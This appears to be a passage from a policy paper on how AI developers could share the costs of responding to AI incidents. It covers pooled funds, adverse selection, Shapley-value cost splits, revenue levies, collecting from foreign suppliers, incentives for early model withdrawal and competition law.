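AI developers have good reason to pool their risks because insurers may be unable to cover the worst incidents. But a pool that charges every member the same price is a bad deal for its safest members.

Suppose three developers expect incidents to cost them $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year on average, and a pool charges each of them the mean, $30 million. The two safer developers would pay less on their own, so they leave, which economists call adverse selection. The price for the third then rises to $60 million, and the pool no longer shares costs because it has only one member.

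Firms will pay more than their expected cost to avoid a ruinous year, but this may not be enough to keep them in a pool that charges everyone the same price. Suppose three developers have expected costs of $10 million, $20 million and $60 million, and each would pay up to 50 percent more. Their limits are then $15 million, $30 million and $90 million. The flat price is the average expected cost, $30 million, so the safest developer leaves. The second would just accept $30 million, but the safest developer's exit raises the price to $40 million, so it leaves too. A flat price would keep all three only if the safest would pay three times its expected cost.

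Harvard University's most generous health plan failed in much this way. In 1995 Harvard began contributing the same amount to whichever plan an employee chose, which made the most generous plan much more expensive to join. Cutler and Reber (1998) found in *Paying for Health Insurance* that younger and healthier employees left the plan, its premiums rose, and it closed within three years.

Shipowners' mutual insurance clubs have lasted for more than a century and cover around 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They set each owner's price partly by its claims record and can charge members that leave. The main clubs share large claims with one another, but each pays roughly the first $10 million of a claim itself. Many ports require proof of insurance, so an owner can't simply go without it.

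A developer may leave the pool even if its price matches its risk, because containment also protects firms that don't pay. Suppose the response in the worked incident can't go ahead until A's rivals guarantee the $250 million that A can't cover, and that their $600 million gain is proportional to revenue, so B gains $133 million, C gains $200 million and D gains $267 million. D would be better off paying the whole $250 million than letting the damage spread, so B and C can refuse and hope that D pays. But B and C would also gain from covering it between them, so D can refuse too. They might argue for days while the agent spreads. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes a similar problem in NATO, where the largest members tended to spend a disproportionate share on defence.

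A fund could keep firms in by offering members something that outsiders can't have. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A response fund could offer the same bargain, but protection from lawsuits is worth least to a safe developer, which expects few of them. In the example above, the protection would have to be worth $20 million a year to the safest firm to keep it in the fund. The protection would also leave some victims with nobody to sue.

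A voluntary fund is more likely to survive competition when the contributions are small. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each put 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund for independent safety tests. That would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, which a company might pay for the sake of its reputation. It is less likely to volunteer to pay an unlimited share of the costs of its competitors' emergencies, so a fund for response costs probably needs compulsory membership.

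### Shares that a group will accept

Compulsory membership doesn't settle how much each firm should pay. If firms can leave a joint project, they must all be willing to accept their shares. Suppose three developers need emergency response teams, and separate teams would cost them $10 million, $20 million and $50 million a year. A team large enough for the biggest developer could also serve the other two, as long as they don't all have an emergency at once, so a joint team would cost $50 million a year and save $30 million.

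Under an equal split, each firm pays $16.7 million. The smallest can run its own team for $10 million, so it leaves. The other two would then pay $25 million each, but the middle firm can run its own team for $20 million, so it leaves too. All three end up with separate teams, and the $30 million saving is lost.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide such costs. If the firms joined one at a time, each could pay whatever it added to the total. That amount depends on the order in which the firms join, so Shapley's method charges each firm its average over every possible order.

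| Order of joining | Smallest adds | Middle adds | Largest adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, middle, largest | $10m | $10m | $30m |
| Smallest, largest, middle | $10m | $0 | $40m |
| Middle, smallest, largest | $0 | $20m | $30m |
| Middle, largest, smallest | $0 | $20m | $30m |
| Largest, smallest, middle | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Largest, middle, smallest | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Average (the Shapley value) | $3.3m | $8.3m | $38.3m |

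Littlechild and Owen (1973) found a shortcut for cases like this one, using the example of aircraft that share a runway. All three firms need the part of the team that the first $10 million pays for, so they split that cost three ways. The middle and largest firms split the next $10 million, and the largest pays the last $30 million alone.

Each firm now pays less than its own team would cost. The smallest and middle firms also have no reason to leave together, because they pay $11.7 million between them and a shared team would cost them $20 million. A split of $9 million, $14 million and $27 million would fail this second test. Each firm would pay less than it would alone, but the two smaller ones would pay $23 million together and could save $3 million by leaving.

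Shapley proved that his is the only method that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole cost.
- Two firms that always add the same cost pay the same.
- A firm that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- If the firms share two projects, each firm's total is the sum of its shares in the two.

These conditions are reasonable, but other ways of dividing the cost can also keep a group together. If the firms paid in proportion to the cost of their own teams, they would pay about $6.3 million, $12.5 million and $31.3 million. No firm would leave, and the largest would prefer this division. The Shapley value can fail to keep a group together if a newcomer adds more cost to a large group than to a small one, for example because its systems are incompatible with everyone else's.

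Firms can also lower their shares by understating what they need. If the middle firm claimed that it needed only a $10 million team, its share would fall from $8.3 million to $3.3 million. The pool could discourage this by giving each member only as much help as it said it needed.

The method suits a permanent team, whose size depends on who belongs to it. It is little help with A's unpaid $250 million, because that debt is the same whichever rivals contribute.

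### When levies raise prices or keep out new firms

A developer is most likely to pass a levy on to customers when the levy rises with each request it serves. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so a levy on revenue would grow with nearly every request. If competition is fierce and every supplier owes the levy, prices should rise by about the full amount. A developer without close competitors may absorb some of it, because a higher price would reduce its sales. In the simplest textbook model of a monopoly, the firm passes on half of a fixed charge per unit. At 0.1 percent, customers would hardly notice either way, since the full levy on a $20 subscription is two cents.

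By contrast, a developer can't reduce a charge based on past revenue by selling less today. If D owes $111 million because of last year's sales, its most profitable price is the same as it was before the charge, so its shareholders bear the cost. Prices may rise later if the charge drives some firms out of business or discourages new ones. They may also rise if developers expect another incident, since this year's sales would then increase their share of the next bill.

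Developers that are losing money to win customers may absorb a small levy for a time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. OpenAI, which had been cutting prices, lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language report.

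Fixed charges are the greatest threat to new firms. A fee of $25 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and 25 percent for one that earns $100 million. Charging a percentage of revenue avoids most of this problem, and exempting small firms removes more of it.

The design of the exemption matters once the charge is large. If firms with revenue below $500 million pay nothing and all others pay 0.1 percent, crossing the line costs $500,000, which would deter few growing companies. If the government charges 5 percent after a serious incident, crossing the line costs $25 million, and a firm just below it would have reason to stop selling for the year. Letting every firm subtract $500 million from the revenue it is charged on, as American banks subtracted $5 billion of deposits, avoids this jump. The law should also count a corporate group's revenue together,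 or a large developer could split itself into exempt companies.

Ball warns against exemptions that depend on how advanced a model is. Today's most advanced models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed technical threshold gradually extends to smaller firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate large developers as companies instead.

An exempt start-up can still cause an incident it can't pay for, so its exemption should cover the levy but not compulsory insurance. High premiums may keep some start-ups out of the market. That is reasonable when the premium is high because the firm is dangerous, but not when it is high because insurers don't understand the firm's product.

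A levy of 0.1 percent on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would take most of a decade to raise $1 billion.

| Revenue figure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Levy per year | Time to raise $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8bn | $40bn | $108m | 9.3 years |
| Latest annualised rate | $81bn (October) | $50bn (November) | $131m | 7.6 years |

These figures are rough. Anthropic's come from its filing, as reported in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, but auditors don't normally check quarterly results or annualised rates. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* also attributes OpenAI's annualised rate to unnamed sources and notes that Reuters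 could not verify it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud partner keeps $30, the first method records $100 and the second $70. A levy law would need its own definition of revenue, ideally the amount the final customer pays, counted once.

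If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, the fund would reach $1 billion, enough to cover four shortfalls like A's, in a little over three years. That growth rate may be optimistic, since OpenAI's annualised rate was reportedly $50 billion in both September and November. A levy of 0.5 percent would raise that amount in less than two years even if revenue didn't grow. Until it reached $1 billion, the fund would need a government loan, as Australia's livestock industries do.

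### Suppliers that a levy misses

A government can easily charge a developer with offices and bank accounts in the country. Charging a foreign developer is harder, and charging one that gives its model away is harder still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a downloadable American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company answers to local courts, but whether the American developer bears any responsibility is unsettled.

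Each supplier that avoids the levy increases what the others must pay. If a fifth of the market pays nothing, the rest must pay 25 percent more to raise the same amount. They also find it harder to pass the cost on to customers, because suppliers that avoid the levy can undercut them. This matters little when the levy is 0.1 percent, but it could matter a great deal after a large incident.

| Where to collect | Foreign hosted models | Downloaded models | Main weakness |
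|---|---|---|---|
| Point of sale | Yes, if the seller registers | No, because there is usually no sale | Free models pay nothing |
| Cloud providers | Only on computers within the country | Yes, on rented computers | Hard to separate AI from other computing |
| Deployers | Yes | Yes | Many payers and little to audit |

The point of sale is the best place to start, because governments already tax digital services there. The EU makes foreign companies that sell online services to consumers register and pay value added tax where the customer lives. Business customers normally report the tax themselves. An AI levy could copy both rules. A bank that bought a model from an unregistered foreign developer would then owe the levy on its purchase.

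Charging foreign firms can provoke their governments even if domestic firms pay the same rate. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A levy that pays for emergency work may be easier to defend than a general tax, especially if the fund also helps foreign victims.

Cloud providers could collect contributions from firms that run downloaded models on rented computers. But developers also rent computers, and Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to computing over a decade, Daily Sabah reports. To avoid charging developers twice, cloud providers could collect only from large customers that can't show they already contribute. They could count hours on AI chips without looking at what the customer was doing.

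Charging every deployer would close most of the remaining gap, but collecting the charge could easily cost more than it raises. Suppose 100,000 businesses run downloaded models on their own machines, each spending $20,000 a year to do so. A charge of 0.1 percent would raise $20 from each, or $2 million in total. It would be better to leave these businesses out, as the oil levy leaves out oil sands.

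A larger charge on publishers of downloadable models might recover more, but it could stop them from publishing. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of such models probably outweighed the extra risk. Hugging Face's investigation, which relied on a downloadable model, is a good example of those benefits.

### Keeping developers careful

Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that would cost $100 million to respond to. A precaution costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 5 percent. The precaution saves an average of $5 million a year, so a developer that bears its own response costs will take it. If four developers share all response costs equally, each bears only a quarter of the cost of its own incidents. The precaution then saves the developer only $1.25 million a year, so the developer drops it, although the group would still gain from it.

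Three rules could restore the incentive. A deductible requires the developer to pay the first part of its own costs before the pool pays anything. A risk-adjusted charge lets safer developers contribute less. The third rule lets the pool pay at once and recover its money later if the developer was careless.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Worth $3m? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays its own costs | $5m | Yes |
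| Four developers share everything | $1.25m | No |
| Developer pays the first $50m, and the four share the rest | $3.1m | Yes, barely |
| Full sharing, with a $2m discount for taking the precaution | $3.25m | Yes |
| Full sharing, but the pool recovers its money from a careless developer half the time | $5m | Yes |

The deductible is the simplest rule because nobody has to judge how careful the developer was, but it works only if the developer can pay it. A start-up with $5 million cannot pay a $50 million deductible, so the pool would need to pay its victims from the first dollar. A discount requires inspectors who can check the precaution, and firms readily dispute such assessments, as Europe's banks have shown.

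Recovering money from careless members gives the strongest incentive in the example because careful developers keep their full cover. The precaution is worth taking even if the pool has only about a 25 percent chance of recovering its money. In practice, the developer holds most of the evidence, a lawsuit may take years, and the most reckless developer may have no money left. The pool should therefore use recovery mainly for clear cases, such as when a developer conceals an incident, and rely on a deductible for ordinary ones.

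### Rewarding early withdrawal

A deductible can make a developer careful before an incident but slow to withdraw a model once it finds a fault. The developer in the earlier example would lose $60 million by withdrawing its model and expects to lose $50 million by waiting. Suppose a pool pays half of any withdrawal costs above a deductible. With a $20 million deductible, the pool pays $20 million, which leaves the developer with a $40 million loss, so it withdraws the model. With a $50 million deductible, the pool pays only $5 million, which leaves the developer with a $55 million loss, so it waits. The deductible should therefore be lower for a withdrawal that prevents an incident than for the cost of an incident.

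A developer may also delay a withdrawal for fear that the pool will treat it as an admission of fault. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, because allowing this would discourage repairs. A pool could apply the same rule to withdrawals and still use other evidence against the developer.

The expected delay depends partly on how badly a recall hurts a company's reputation. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost far more from American drug and car recalls than the recalls directly cost, and that competitors' shares fell too. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) rechecked the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses. The penalty probably varies a lot between industries, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

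There is better evidence that recalls can hurt innocent competitors. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examines Christmas sales after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, many of them over lead paint. Infant and preschool toys from manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent less than expected. If AI customers react the same way, rivals have a financial reason to help pay for fast containment. But rivals could gain sales instead, because a deployer that loses one model usually has to buy another, whereas a parent can choose a gift other than a toy.

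Companies also seem to wait for a competitor to issue a recall first. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly five decades of American car recalls and found that almost three quarters came in clusters. The first recall in a cluster cost its maker as much as 67 percent more in share value than the ones that followed. Some clustering could have innocent causes, such as several carmakers buying the same part, but the larger loss gives every carmaker a reason not to be first.

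AI developers that use similar training methods could face the same problem if they all discover the same flaw. A pool could pay 40 percent of the first developer's withdrawal costs, 20 percent for those that follow within a week, and nothing after that. The developer with the $60 million cost would receive $24 million for withdrawing first, more than enough to reverse its decision. An independent engineer would have to confirm the flaw before the pool paid.

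### What competition law allows

Rivals have to talk to one another to set up a fund, and those talks can break antitrust law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

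| Agreement between rival developers | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Share technical signs of an attack, or a repair | Usually lawful |
| Hire a joint response team and divide its cost | Usually lawful if firms can join on fair terms |
| Withdraw similar models together | Risky without a government order |
| Delay new models until safety research catches up | Risky |
| Add the same "safety surcharge" to customers' bills | Almost certainly illegal |
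| Divide A's former customers among themselves | Almost certainly illegal |

The first row has official support. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for AI but says it may not settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such coordination as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

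The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint ventures partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh their benefits, and a venture that has notified the government owes at most actual damages if it loses a lawsuit, instead of triple. The Act would fit joint research on containment tools better than a fund that pays for recalls.

EU law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, but allows them if they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. In 1999 the Commission let washing machine manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because customers would save electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875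 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a minimum standard for emergency response, but not on a maximum.

An independent administrator would reduce the risk in both places. Ball argues that developers could break competition law by sharing safety information directly, so a third party should handle it. Koivula and Tlaie recommend an independent non-profit for their fund partly for this reason. Members of a response fund could send the administrator their revenue and security records, and it would tell each member only what that member owed. The administrator should also let any developer join on published terms, because a pool that controls the best response team could otherwise use that control to shut out a new competitor.

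Americans now disagree over whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow one for safety work, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request for protection that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

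Most of the antitrust debate is about slowing development, which is much harder to justify under current law than paying for an emergency. Miller believes, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this in November and offered two answers, one of which was that existing principles are enough. That answer seems right for a response fund.

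Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The present head of its competition division has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Reviews often take months, so a pool should get one before an emergency. In 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days, and they could do the same for AI incidents.

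A business review doesn't stop private lawsuits, however. One plaintiff reportedly sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds the legal theory plausible but the evidence of harm to consumers weak. ChatGPT wrote that analysis, so it deserves little weight, but private claims remain a risk.

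A statute is therefore needed mainly to make developers pay. Without one, a careful firm can leave the pool, a foreign firm can ignore it, and a large firm can wait for the others to pay. A compulsory charge would also reduce the competition law problem, because the government would set the formula and each developer would only have to pay its bill. The same statute could let officials order several developers to withdraw similar models, so the developers would not have to agree among themselves to do it.

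### The worked incident when a rival escapes

After A has paid its $150 million, B, C and D owe the remaining $250 million. In the table's second column, inspectors adjust revenue for risk by multiplying B's by 0.8, C's by 1 and D's by 1.5, using Europe's range for banks. The last two columns assume that D is a foreign company. In one it pays nothing, and in the other it pays a charge on its domestic sales, which are half of its revenue.

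| Who pays the shortfall | By revenue | Adjusted for risk | D escapes | D pays on domestic sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer B | $56m | $38m | $100m | $71m |
| Developer C | $83m | $71m | $150m | $107m |
| Developer D | $111m | $142m | $0 | $71m |
| Total (before rounding) | $250m | $250m | $250m | $250m |

When D escapes paying, B and C still gain more from the containment than they pay, by $33 million and $50 million respectively. But neither would cover the whole $250 million alone, so under a voluntary arrangement either could stop the response by refusing to contribute. A compulsory charge prevents this, although B and C would still pay to protect a larger competitor. The charge on domestic sales recovers $71 million of the $111 million that D would owe under a charge on all its revenue.

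The risk adjustment costs D an extra $30 million. That gives D a reason to improve before the next incident if it knows what would lower its score, but also a reason to spend up to $30 million disputing the score.
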